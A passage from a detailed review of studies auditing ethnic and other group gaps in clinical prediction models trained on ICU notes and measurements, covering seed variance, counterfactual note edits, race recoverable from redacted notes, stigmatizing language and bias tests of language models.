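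Recall was lower for Hispanic patients in all seven tasks with a significant recall gap, but their specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged) was higher in all 20 tasks with a significant specificity gap. The model also flagged a smaller share of Hispanic patients in all 18 tasks where that share differed significantly. The "Other" group had the same pattern.

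Zhang and colleagues suggest that low recall for Black and Hispanic patients may reflect their lower use of health care. Differences in base rates could also lower recall, as in the earlier invented example, where a calibrated model missed a larger share of the deaths in the low-risk group but raised fewer false alarms there. Hispanic patients may have had lower rates of many of the 25 conditions.

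The results by insurance support this reading. Medicare patients, who are mainly aged 65 or over, had 33 significant recall gaps, 85% of them in their favour, and 48 significant specificity gaps, 94% of them against them. A single threshold would produce this pattern in a group with high rates of disease, even if the model's risk estimates were equally good for everyone.

### What a count of tasks can show

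Counting significant tasks gives weaker evidence than a single test with enough patients. With 57 tests per group at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three significant results, and the White group had only four. The number of false positives is probably higher than three, because each group was compared with whichever other group differed from it most, which selects the largest of several noisy gaps.

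The direction of the gaps is more informative. All ten gaps went against the "Other" group, and all seven went against Hispanic patients. If a coin toss decided the direction of each gap, the first result would occur about once in 1,000 tries and the second once in 128. For Black patients, a split as lopsided as one out of five would occur about 20% of the time.

Even these figures assume that the tasks are independent, which they aren't. The tasks use overlapping sets of patients, nearly every diagnosis appears twice, and the three broad categories combine the others. A few Hispanic patients with several diagnoses and unusually thin notes could therefore lower recall in many tasks.

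A count of significant gaps also doesn't show how large the gaps are. Hypertension affects 41% of the patients and shock only 7%, so a small gap for hypertension may be statistically significant when a much larger one for shock is not. A hospital would need to know the size of the gap and its margin of error, which a single test of mortality with enough deaths in each group would give.

The corrected counts also need some caution, because the number of significant recall gaps for Medicare patients rises from 33 to 35 after the correction. The correction can only remove significant results when it is applied to the same tests, so the two tables must come from slightly different calculations.

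### Changing only the random seed

A number called the seed determines a neural network's random starting values and the shuffled order of its training patients. In *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) measured how much the choice of seed changes the gaps between groups.

They trained classifiers based on ClinicalBERT on MIMIC-III notes, using up to ten 512-token passages from the end of each patient's record. The tasks were to predict death in hospital and the 25 conditions. For each task, they used 1,000 pairs of random seeds, one for the starting values and one for the order of the data, and kept everything else the same.

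The mortality test set had 2,591 patients, but few from the smaller groups. The table shows estimated deaths, based on the overall death rate of 13%, and margins of error from a standard formula, assuming a true AUC of 0.85.

| Group | Test patients | Deaths (approx.) | 95% margin for the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,860 | 242 | ±0.03 |
| Black | 226 | 29 | ±0.09 |
| Hispanic | 84 | 11 | ±0.15 |
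| Asian | 49 | 6 | ±0.20 |

With six deaths, the AUC falls by 0.17 if one of the patients who died moves from above all the survivors in the risk ranking to below them.

Amir and colleagues subtracted the overall AUC from each group's AUC. Across all random seeds, the differences for mortality reached roughly 0.4 in either direction, judging by the axes of their plots. But many seeds produced poor models that no developer would use. Among seeds whose validation AUC was within 0.01 of the best, the differences stayed within about 0.04 for mortality but still ranged from about −0.10 to 0.05 for shock. The seed can therefore change an audit's result considerably, but for mortality it seems to matter less than the small number of deaths, at least once the poor models are excluded.

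To check the role of sample size, they cut every group in the test set to the size of the smallest. The results for White patients then varied about as much as those for minority patients. So the results for minority groups are less stable mostly because the test set contains few of their patients, although having few in the training data may also contribute.

The team also tried to find seeds that gave both high accuracy and small gaps. This didn't work, because in most tasks the gaps on the validation data had little or no correlation with the gaps on the test data. A developer who picks the model with the smallest validation gaps may therefore be picking one whose gaps were small by chance.

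They then repeated 29 of the 57 tasks from Zhang and colleagues with 100 seeds each. The "Other" group averaged 10.0 significant recall gaps, with 6% in its favour, and Hispanic patients averaged 5.1, with 8% in their favour. Both disadvantages therefore persist when the seed changes. Black patients averaged 3.8 significant gaps. The share in their favour averaged 38% but varied widely (standard deviation 21 percentage points), so the evidence of low recall for Black patients is much less stable. All 100 runs used the same test patients, however, so all of these results could still reflect an unusual sample.

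The order of the training data contributes more to the variation between runs than the starting values do. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on census records and photographs of faces. The gap between men and women varied about as much when they changed only the order of the data as when they changed both, but much less when they changed only the starting values.

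The most recent training examples had the strongest influence, so the gap also fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next within a single run. Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring these fluctuations instead of training many models, to save computation. The shortcut may not work as well for ICU notes, but an auditor could try it with almost no extra work.

The 2018 model largely avoids this problem because it uses penalised logistic regression, which has a best solution that the software should reach from any starting point. The model's uncertainty therefore comes mainly from which patients are in the training and test data.

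### Measurements instead of notes

In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) audited a widely used benchmark model for MIMIC-III. The model is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and predicts death in hospital from 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, taken over the first 48 hours. It does not use notes. The researchers tested it on MIMIC-III and on 6,407 ICU stays at Stanford between 2014 and 2019, then retrained it on the Stanford data.

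| Test | AUC (95% interval) | Recall at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on MIMIC-III | 0.861 (0.842–0.879) | 25.5% |
| Trained on MIMIC-III, tested at Stanford | 0.827 (0.810–0.843) | 18.6% |
| Trained and tested at Stanford | 0.872 (0.839–0.904) | 18.4% |

The model missed about three-quarters of the deaths in Boston and four-fifths of those at Stanford. Its accuracy in Boston was still 89.6%, barely above the 88.4% it would have reached by predicting that every patient survived.

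Black patients had a lower AUC than White patients in all three tests. Death rates are unlikely to explain the difference, because Black patients died slightly less often than White patients in the Boston test data (9.7% against 11.3%) and slightly more often at Stanford (9.3% against 8.7%). Röösli and colleagues suggest that the small number of Black patients may be part of the cause, but they point out that Asian and Hispanic patients, who were also few in the Boston data, did not have such a clear disadvantage.

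Deaths among Black patients are again few, with 33 in total at Stanford and probably about 28 in the Boston test set, so each AUC has a margin of roughly ±0.09. If the retraining experiment held out a fifth of the Stanford data, its test set had only about five deaths among Black patients, so its result adds little. Agreement between the two hospitals is still better evidence than a single test because their patients are different. It is the strongest sign in these audits that a mortality model ranks Black patients less accurately.

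Stanford also provides a better test for Asian and Hispanic patients than MIMIC-III because it had more deaths in both groups. About 105 Asian patients and 116 Hispanic patients died, compared with about 21 in each group in the quarter of the data that the 2018 study used for testing. The Boston model's AUC for both groups was similar to or slightly higher than its AUC for White patients. Hispanic patients at Stanford died more often than White patients (11.4% against 8.7%), the reverse of the pattern in Boston, so the low zero-one loss that the 2018 audit found for Hispanic patients in Boston probably wouldn't carry over to Stanford.

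Calibration showed a different pattern. In Boston, the model overestimated the average risk of Hispanic patients. At Stanford, its average predicted risk across all patients was 7.0%, but 10.2% died. After retraining, its average predicted risk was closest to the true death rate for Black patients, even though it was worst at ranking them by risk. Both can be true because the average can be about right even when the model assigns high risk to the wrong patients.

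Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, found smaller ethnic differences. They trained five neural networks on the first 24 hours of 43,005 ICU stays, using 164 variables and no notes. Overall AUCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.955. They compared groups by ethnicity, sex, marital status, age and insurance, and the largest AUC gap within any of these was 0.08. They describe the models as "quite fair across ethnic groups".

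Some of the high accuracy may come from information that staff wouldn't have had during the stay. The variables include 33 types of illness identified from diagnosis codes, which hospitals usually assign afterwards. Meng and colleagues removed patients whose ethnicity was unknown. Those patients had the highest death rate in MIMIC-III, so the audit left out the group most likely to differ from the others.

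Groups with higher death rates had lower AUCs, with a correlation of −0.92. A group's death rate doesn't enter the formula for its AUC, so this isn't the arithmetic effect that raises zero-one loss in such groups. Age is a better explanation. Among all adults, a model can rank many patients correctly just because the old die more often than the young. Among patients aged 78 or over, most of that advantage disappears, and many of the survivors are also very ill.

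The correlation combines all types of groups, so it is weak evidence about ethnicity. Each patient also belongs to several groups, so the reported p-value (below 0.00001) is too small. In the benchmark audit, the results for Black patients in Boston showed the opposite pattern, with a lower AUC despite a lower death rate.

The models performed worse on patients with cancer, as in the 2018 study. Among patients with metastatic or blood cancers, the overall AUC fell to between 0.80 and 0.88, and the largest gap between groups grew to 0.11. Results also varied widely between models. For the smallest group of these patients, one network had an AUC of 0.55, little better than guessing, while another had an AUC of 0.86.

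### Notes and measurements on the same patients

These audits can't show whether notes widen or narrow the gaps, because they differ in much more than their inputs. A fair test needs the same patients and outcome with notes alone, measurements alone and both together. Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, came closest to this. (John Chen, the first author, is not the Irene Chen of the 2018 audit.)

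They trained a neural network on up to 1,536 tokens of the latest notes and used the 17-variable benchmark LSTM for the measurements. A logistic regression combined the two predicted risks. For death in hospital, the AUC was 0.841 with notes alone and 0.886 with both. The benchmark's developers had reported 0.862 with measurements alone, on a slightly different set of patients. Notes therefore seem to help. Hsu and colleagues found almost no benefit, probably because they compared notes with a much fuller set of measurements.

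John Chen and colleagues found that combining the two models improved overall accuracy but left the largest gap in recall between racial groups about the same. However, this result is for disorders of lipid metabolism, such as high cholesterol, which they chose because that task had the most even balance of cases and non-cases. Their detailed plot for mortality compares insurance groups, so it does not show how errors differ between ethnic groups.

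So no one has shown whether clinical notes make ethnic gaps in mortality prediction larger or smaller than measurements do. Either is plausible, since notes may carry bias but may also contain information that the measurements miss.

The experiment would not be difficult, since MIMIC-III has notes and measurements for most of the same patients. Researchers would train models on notes alone, measurements alone, and both together, then report how each group's FNR, FPR and calibration change. Testing every model on the same patients would cancel much of the chance variation, but MIMIC-III may still have too few deaths among Asian and Hispanic patients to detect anything but a large effect.

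### Thirty combined groups

Audits of one attribute at a time can miss problems that affect, say, Black women but not Black men. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) divided MIMIC-IV patients by ethnicity (five groups), gender (two) and type of insurance (three) at once, which gives 30 combinations. Their LSTM used measurements, diagnoses and demographic data, but no notes.

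The test set had 4,400 ICU stays and 494 deaths. The combined groups ranged from 9 to 817 patients, and half had five deaths or fewer. The results by combined group come from a version of the model whose final layers the researchers had retrained on equal numbers from all 30 combinations, so they don't show how the original model treated each group.

The most striking contrast was between Black women with Medicare and Black women with "Other" insurance. With the threshold at 50%, the model identified 17 of 18 deaths in the first group but only 2 of 5 in the second. The 95% intervals for recall are about 74–99% and 12–77%. For two groups chosen in advance, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But these two stood out among many possible pairs, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

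Al Noman and colleagues argue that the differences also occur in larger groups, and cite the four largest groups of White patients, where recall ranged from 68% to 78%. But these groups had between 41 and 101 deaths each, few enough that chance would produce a range at least this wide more than half the time if all four had the same true recall.

The differences in false positive rate are more convincing, because survivors are far more numerous. They mostly follow insurance:

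| Group | FPR with Medicare: women, men | FPR with "Other" insurance: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| White | 22%, 23% | 15%, 19% |
| "Other" ethnicity | 37%, 34% | 21%, 23% |

Medicare patients are older on average, and White patients with Medicare died more often than those with "Other" insurance (about 13% versus 8%). The extra false alarms therefore probably also result from applying one threshold to groups with different risks. This result shows little sign of a problem specific to one combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance.

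The clearest ethnic difference, which appears without combining any groups, is between the "Other" group and White patients. The model identified at least 109 of the 116 deaths (94%) in the "Other" group, but only 75% of deaths among White patients. It also wrongly predicted death for 28% of survivors in the "Other" group, against 21% of White survivors. It identified 80% of deaths among Black patients, but there were only 41 deaths in that group, so the difference from White patients could easily be due to chance.

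This reverses the result for "Other" in the audit by Zhang and colleagues, where the group had the lowest recall in many tasks. The two groups are probably not comparable. Zhang's team dropped patients of unknown ethnicity. In the 2026 data, "Other" makes up 15% of patients and has a death rate of 17%, which suggests that it includes such patients. The model also receives demographic data, so it could learn to associate a missing ethnicity with a higher risk of death. High recall in this group may therefore reflect how the hospital records ethnicity more than how well the model works for any minority.

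A 50% threshold also means something different in each study. It gave a recall of about 25% in the Boston test by Röösli and colleagues and 75% for White patients in the 2026 study. Of the White patients whom the 2026 model gave a risk of 50% or more, only about 29% died. At least half would have died if the model were calibrated, so it overestimated their risk. Comparing error rates between these studies without first recalibrating the models would be misleading.

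### Large language models

Large language models can read much longer notes than BERT, but they create new problems for an audit. When a model answers only yes or no, as in the *BRIDGE* test, researchers can't check whether a gap between groups would disappear at another threshold. Many of these models can also give different answers to the same question, so a single run may mislead much as a single seed can.

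In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared such models with a more specialised system for predicting type 2 diabetes from earlier notes. The results therefore bear only indirectly on ICU deaths. The notes covered 3,332 patients from a private collection at a US hospital and 5,802 patients from MIMIC-IV.

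One of their systems has a smaller language model check the predictions of a larger one. The other is a graph neural network, which uses a graph of the events in the notes and their order. They report that the language-model systems behaved inconsistently across demographic groups, even when given demographic information. The graph network was generally fairer, although it did not explicitly use that information.

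The researchers matched each test patient who developed diabetes with one who did not, based on age, gender and race. Each demographic group should therefore have had roughly the same base rate, so differences in base rates can't easily explain the gaps, as they might in the mortality audits. But the MIMIC-IV test set had only 291 patients, most of them White, so some of the inconsistency could be the same small-sample noise that Amir and colleagues found with BERT.

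The comparison also included Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Language models have improved greatly since then, and the gap between ethnic groups in an old model doesn't reliably predict the size or direction of the gap in a current one. A hospital considering a current model would have to audit that exact version on its own patients, with its own prompt and threshold.

### The audits side by side

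| Study | Data | Input | Model | Groups | Measure | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Notes, age and severity scores | BERT | Five ethnic groups | Recall in 57 tasks | Lower for Hispanic patients and "Other"; no ethnic result for death alone |
| Amir and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Notes | ClinicalBERT, 1,000 pairs of seeds | Four ethnic groups | AUC relative to all patients | Varies with the seed, most of all in small groups |
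| John Chen and colleagues | MIMIC-III | Notes, measurements and both | Two neural networks, combined | Five ethnic groups | Recall for lipid disorders | Gap about the same after combining the inputs |
| Röösli and colleagues | MIMIC-III and Stanford | Measurements | LSTM | Five ethnic groups | AUC for death | Lower for Black than for White patients at both hospitals |
| Meng and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | Measurements and diagnoses | Five neural networks | Five ethnic groups, plus sex, age and others | AUC for death | Small ethnic gaps; lower in groups with more deaths |
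| Al Noman and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | Measurements, diagnoses and demographic data | LSTM, retrained on balanced groups | 30 combined groups | Recall and FPR for death | More deaths found and more false alarms in "Other" than among White patients |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | MIMIC-IV and a private collection | Notes | Language models and a graph network | Demographic groups | Performance in predicting diabetes | Inconsistent for the language models |

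## Experiments on the wording of the notes

Audits compare different patients, so if a model misses more deaths in one group, the cause may be the patients' illnesses, their death rate, the way staff wrote about them or chance. The audits of MIMIC-III could rarely separate these causes. Experiments on the wording change only the text of a patient's notes, so any change in the predicted risk must come from the edit. In most of these experiments, stating a patient's ethnicity has had a small or inconsistent effect. But models can also predict race from notes that no longer mention it, so the effect of a single word is a poor guide to how race affects predictions for real patients.

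### Adding an ethnicity to the note

*What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) reports the most direct experiment on predicted deaths. It used five versions of each of 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III. One version did not mention ethnicity, and the other four described the patient as White, African American, Hispanic or Asian. Three BERT models then predicted death in hospital for every version. The models had the same architecture and were trained on MIMIC-III outcomes in the same way, but were pretrained on different collections of text.

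| Ethnicity in the note | PubMedBERT: average risk | CORe: average risk | BioBERT: average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| White | 32.9% | 23.5% | 11.9% |
| African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |
| Hispanic | 33.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Asian | 33.0% | 23.8% | 11.8% |

Any mention of ethnicity lowered the average predicted risk of death, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points. Van Aken and colleagues point out that White and African American patients received the lowest risks, but which of the two was lower depended on the model, so this is not a consistent racial bias in predicted mortality. Changing "White" to "African American" raised the average risk by 0.4 points in CORe, lowered it by 0.3 in BioBERT and made no difference in PubMedBERT.

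The choice of model mattered far more. On the same notes, with no ethnicity mentioned, the average predicted risk ranged from 12.0% to 33.3%, even though all three models ranked patients about equally well (AUC 0.83 to 0.84). The death rate in MIMIC-III is 11.5%, so two of the models probably overestimated the risk badly.

The averages could hide larger effects if some patients' risks rose and others' fell. The table also covers only one trained version of each model. The order of the groups might well change after retraining, given how much the random seed affected the results of Amir and colleagues.

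Oddly, the predicted risk falls whichever ethnicity the note states. One possible explanation is that patients who survived were more likely to have their ethnicity recorded, perhaps because staff had more time to talk to them or their families. The model would then have learned a pattern in how staff write notes.

The effects on diagnoses were more worrying. In CORe and BioBERT, the words "African American" reduced the predicted probability of many diagnoses. PubMedBERT gave African American patients higher probabilities of hypertension and drug abuse.

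Real notes rarely differ in this way, however. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) used MIMIC-III discharge summaries for Black and White adults only, and just 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. Notes on Black and White patients also differ in the illnesses they describe, what nurses observed and how they wrote it down. Inserting a word changes none of this, so a model could pass this test and still work worse for one group.

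### Adding race as an input

In *AI/ML Trustworthiness for Medical Predictions*, Karim, Pias and colleagues trained each model with and without the patient's race or gender and compared the predictions, a method they call differential impact testing (DiffImp). An LSTM and a small Transformer (the type of network on which BERT is based) received 17 measurements from the first 48 hours, and BERT received the same measurements written out as text, so none of the models used clinical notes.

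Adding race hardly changed overall performance, but it had large effects in small groups. In MIMIC-III, the LSTM's recall of deaths among Asian patients fell from 0.79 to 0.46, a relative drop of 41.9%. The Transformer's recall among Hispanic patients fell from 0.90 to 0.60, a relative drop of 33.3%.

These drops involve very few patients. The published percentages are consistent with a test set that had 63 Asian patients, 13 of whom died, so the LSTM missed about four more deaths per run. For Hispanic patients, the percentages are consistent with about ten deaths, and the Transformer missed three more of them. The Transformer's recall did not fall for the same Asian patients, and its recall for Hispanic patients rose from 0.37 to 0.42 in the eICU data.

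Retrained models also differ in more than the race field. Each model starts from new random values, and Karim and colleagues chose a new decision threshold each time. The thresholds generally rose when the models received demographic data, which may be why the LSTM's recall in MIMIC-III fell in every racial group. With three runs per setting, the differences were not statistically significant, so they are very weak evidence that including race harms Asian or Hispanic patients.

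### Recognising race in redacted notes

Adam and colleagues tested whether a model can predict a patient's race from notes that don't state it. They first trained a model to predict race and searched its most predictive words for explicit mentions of race. They then deleted "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White" from the nursing notes of 28,032 MIMIC-III patients. They did the same with 3,554,802 notes on 29,807 patients at Columbia, where they also removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospital names that could indicate race.

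The best model combined logistic regression on word counts with a large set of decision trees. It distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 in MIMIC-III and 0.78 at Columbia. Among patients with diabetes, the AUCs were still 0.80 and 0.76. They also stayed above 0.7 in every type of ICU, so differences in where the hospitals treated Black and White patients can't explain the result.

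An earlier study of MIMIC notes by Willie Boag and colleagues (2018) reached an AUC of only 0.62 when it tried to separate White patients from everyone else. Merging all the other groups may explain the low score, since words typical of notes on Black patients may be rare in notes on Asian patients. Missing data may also have lowered it. In the 2018 cohort of Chen and colleagues, half of the patients not recorded as White belong to the "Other" group, where ethnicity is mostly unknown. If Boag's team kept such patients, some of their "non-White" patients were probably White.

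Adam and colleagues also showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes, half of them about Black patients. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. Adam and colleagues conclude that human reviewers probably wouldn't notice if a model relied on race.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that the model predicts better than physicians from the same notes. The team chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had classified incorrectly and two for which its prediction was uncertain. The model's accuracy on these ten notes would also have been about 50%. Its AUC of 0.83 was based on all the nursing notes from a stay, while the physicians saw only one note per patient.

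### Which words give race away

Some of the predictive words have an obvious clinical or cultural explanation, but others don't.

| Words | Typical of notes on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "sickle", "asthma", "htn" (hypertension) | Black patients | The conditions are more common |
| "mongolian" | Black patients | A bluish birthmark often seen on babies with darker skin |
| "baptist", "bible" | Black patients | Religion |
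| "russian", "kosher", "hebrew" | White patients | Origin, language or religion |
| "reddened", "ecchymotic" (bruised), "pale", "rash" | White patients | No clinical reason; staff may miss these signs on darker skin |
| "husband", "father" | White patients | Partly differences in marriage |
| "difficult", "demanding" | Black patients | Partly judgements about the patient |

The skin-related words matter most for care. ICU patients often can't move and are prone to pressure injuries, so nurses need to notice damaged skin early. If they miss it more often in Black patients, a model gets less information about those patients. Adam and colleagues stress that their analysis can't prove this, because it compares only the words in the notes.

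Marriage explains only part of the difference in family words. Among married women in MIMIC-III, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. "Difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients, but this difference is harder to interpret because some of these notes contain "difficult stick", which means that a vein is hard to find. "Very difficult", which more often sounds like a judgement, appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients.

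Removing the skin-related words reduced the AUC from 0.83 to 0.76. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race reduced it only to 0.73. The rest of the signal is spread over many words, each only slightly more common in one group. Deleting more of them would also remove clinical information that a model for ICU patients should use, such as whether a patient has sickle cell disease or asthma.

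### When hidden race does harm

A model can detect race without being unfair. For example, a model that uses asthma to predict breathing problems relies on something related to race, but asthma may also be medically relevant to the prediction. Adam and colleagues accept this and use a simulation to show how harm could arise.

One experiment used the real, redacted notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half of the patients an invented condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain. The treatment was then assigned with a racial bias. With a bias of ten percentage points, for example, 80% of the eligible White patients received it but only 70% of the eligible Black patients. A logistic regression was trained to predict treatment from the notes and the invented condition, without access to the patient's race. Apart from the racial bias, the condition and treatment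 were assigned at random, so the notes could improve the predictions only by revealing race.

The model reproduced about a third of the bias. A 10-point gap in the training data led to a 3-point gap in its recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of almost 10 points.

A simple calculation shows why only part of the bias gets through. Suppose the notes imply, on average, a 67% chance of being Black for Black patients and a 33% chance for White patients. The model can then pass on

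30 × (0.67 − 0.33) ≈ 10 points.

If the notes identified race perfectly, it could pass on all 30.

The simulation applies directly to models that learn from clinicians' decisions, such as whom to treat. It is less clearly relevant to mortality, which depends only partly on decisions, such as those to stop treatment. A mortality model that recognises race can learn that Black patients in the Boston ICUs died less often than White patients, and lower its risk predictions for Black patients. This adjustment could improve calibration if the difference reflects real differences in risk, but it could mislead doctors at another hospital if the difference comes from who entered the ICU or where patients went to die.

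### Stigmatizing language

Words such as "noncompliant" or "drug seeking" can express a low opinion of a patient. In *Echoes of Biases*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched 566,597 MIMIC-III notes for 33 such keywords and found at least one in 21.49% of them. The share was 24.23% for Black patients, 22.72% for Hispanic patients, 22.37% for White patients and 19.25% for Asian patients.

The true share of stigmatizing notes must be lower, because the keyword list includes "narcotics", a class of painkillers, and "compliance", which in intensive care often refers to how easily the lungs stretch. The small difference between Black and White patients could also come from the mix of notes, because the keywords appeared in about 26% of physicians' notes but only 7% of nurses' notes.

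Liu and colleagues trained a Transformer on the notes, then added a sentence to every note in the test set to measure the effect on mortality prediction. The table shows the share of notes on patients who died that were flagged by the model at a 50% threshold (recall).

| Added sentence | Recall of deaths | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.31% | – |
| The patient is Caucasian | 45.97% | −0.34 |
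| The patient is African American | 40.63% | −5.68 |
| The patient has a history of drug abuse | 42.68% | −3.63 |
| Caucasian, with a history of drug abuse | 41.35% | −4.96 |
| African American, with a history of drug abuse | 36.55% | −9.76 |

The effect of "African American" is much larger here than van Aken and colleagues' results would suggest. The two studies used different measures, and recall can change noticeably when many predictions lie just above the threshold, even if the average risk hardly moves. The extra text alone can't explain the drop in recall, because the "Caucasian" sentence had almost no effect. The drop is the clearest sign in these experiments that a stated race can make a mortality model miss more deaths, although it comes from a single model that was not pretrained on other text.

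Mentioning drug abuse lowered recall by similar amounts for "African American" and "Caucasian". Without the phrase about drug abuse, recall was 5.3 points lower with "African American" than with "Caucasian", and with the phrase it was 4.8 points lower. These figures don't support the argument, also made by Liu and colleagues, that stigmatizing language adds to the racial disadvantage.

The main example is also unconvincing. Adding "African American" to one short note reduced the predicted risk from 48% to 32%, but with the word "combative" masked, the same addition raised it from 60% to 64%. The patient had fallen down some steps and lost consciousness, so "combative" may well describe a symptom of a head injury. Across all test notes with keywords, deleting the keywords raised recall of deaths by only 1.07 points.

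Liu and colleagues then retrained the model without the keywords. With notes from the first 24 hours, the gap in F1 score between White and Black patients shrank from 2.97 points to 0.05. However, these figures seem unstable. When the team removed only the keywords written by clinicians who shared many patients with colleagues, Black patients' F1 score rose to 4.7 points above that of White patients. It is hard to see why removing fewer keywords would affect one group so much, and chance differences between training runs are a likely explanation.

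A cleaner experiment avoids keyword lists by writing each statement in two ways. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine large language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They changed the wording but kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same. In one version, for example, the patient "still has 10/10 pain", and in the other he "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10.

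Stigmatizing wording led all nine models to recommend less intensive care. One stigmatizing sentence had a significant effect, and more sentences had a larger one. The wording affected the recommendations far more than the patient's stated race did. Having a model reason for longer reduced the effect more than asking it to rewrite the case neutrally before deciding, but neither removed it.

However, some of the paired sentences differ in more than tone. "Poor effort" in a movement test implies a different finding from movement "limited by discomfort", and a doctor might reasonably respond differently. The scoring also gives the most points to the most comprehensive care, which is not always the best care. Still, the experiment shows that the way staff describe a patient affects current models' responses. If clinicians write more harshly about one group, a model could treat that group worse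 even if it does not use stated race at all.

### Tests with current language models

Recent tests of stated race have had mixed results, partly because they concern different decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, some with several settings, on cases of pain. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them through the patient's name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings were practically equal across groups, but the results for opioids were less precise, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

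Their test also shows why an experiment needs a baseline: language models don't always repeat their answers, so some will change after an edit by chance. *Instability Floors* (2026) calls the rate of these chance changes the instability floor. According to Young and Matthews, it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. If 10% of a model's answers change when researchers swap the patient's race, that may be a strong effect or only noise, depending on the model's floor.

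Young and Matthews cite research in which stating a race changed models' answers differently than signaling it in another way, such as with a name. A model may have learned to respond carefully to an explicit label but not to a name, so they used two names per group to reduce the influence of any one name.

*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) tested 12 combinations of race and sex in emergency triage, using MIMIC-IV records, and found gaps between some combinations. Triage is the assessment of how urgently a patient needs care, so the result doesn't directly apply to predicting deaths in the ICU.

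In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating van Aken and colleagues' experiment. They changed the ethnicity in 1,001 admission notes of ICU patients from MIMIC-IV and used eight language models to predict death and length of stay. Where the effects were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for White and Asian/Pacific patients. The average effects were small, but changing race or gender moved up to 23% of the predictions to another category.

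Those predictions were close to guesses, so a small change could easily alter them. The models chose among four equally common lengths of stay and, with full notes, were right only 29% of the time on average. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues report the effects of ethnicity on predictions of length of stay but not on predictions of death, so the experiment doesn't show whether it affects those too. The models also predicted death poorly from full notes, with an average accuracy of 62%, whereas predicting survival for every patient would have been right 93% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

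Ahsan and Wallace studied two smaller language models, both versions of Google's Gemma 2, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One feature responded to "African American" but also to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. This feature alone separated Black from White patients in MIMIC-III with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

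They then strengthened this feature while the models processed summaries of hospital stays. The share of patients the models flagged as at risk of becoming "belligerent" rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature linked to White patients changed this share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. They strengthened the features much more than a real note would, so the experiment shows an association inside the models but doesn't measure its effect in normal use.

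Switching off the race-related features had little effect in more realistic tasks, such as judging whether a patient was at risk of a disease. It changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%, perhaps because information about race is mixed with clinical information inside a model, much as it is in the notes. The models' written explanations did not help to detect the problem, since none of them mentioned race after the change that made many more patients seem "belligerent".

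## Experiments in reducing the gaps

Several teams have tried to reduce the gaps between groups without collecting new data, but none has clearly improved predictions of ICU death for a disadvantaged ethnic group. The largest reported gain, on the kind of notes Chen and colleagues used in 2018, came mainly from predicting death for many more patients of every ethnicity.

### Changing the data, the training or the output

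A developer can try to reduce the gaps by changing the data, the training or the output. Changes to the data usually give patients from a small group more weight or sample them more often. Changes to the training add a second aim to overall accuracy, such as a low error in the worst-off group. Changes to the output, known as post-processing, adjust the predictions separately for each group without changing the model, which is useful to a hospital that has bought a model and can't retrain it.

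The best-known form of post-processing comes from Moritz Hardt and co-authors (2016). It equalizes both error rates by giving each group its own threshold and, where that isn't enough, making some predictions at random. The invented groups A and B from the first part of this report show why random predictions can be needed. With thresholds of 50% in group A and 20% in group B, the model misses half of the deaths in each group, but it falsely flags 12.5% of the survivors in A and 17.4% in B. To match the two groups, the software could follow the model for 87% of the patients in A and toss a coin for the other 13%. Group A's FNR would stay at 50%, and its FPR would rise to 17.4%.

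The error rates are now equal, but nobody in group B is better off, and some patients in group A get a prediction unrelated to their condition. Chen and colleagues reject this kind of randomization for severity scores. Using separate thresholds without the coin toss avoids this objection, but can rarely equalize both error rates at once. Both methods also require each patient's ethnicity at the time of the prediction, and the Boston hospital often had no record of it.

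### Minimax Pareto fairness

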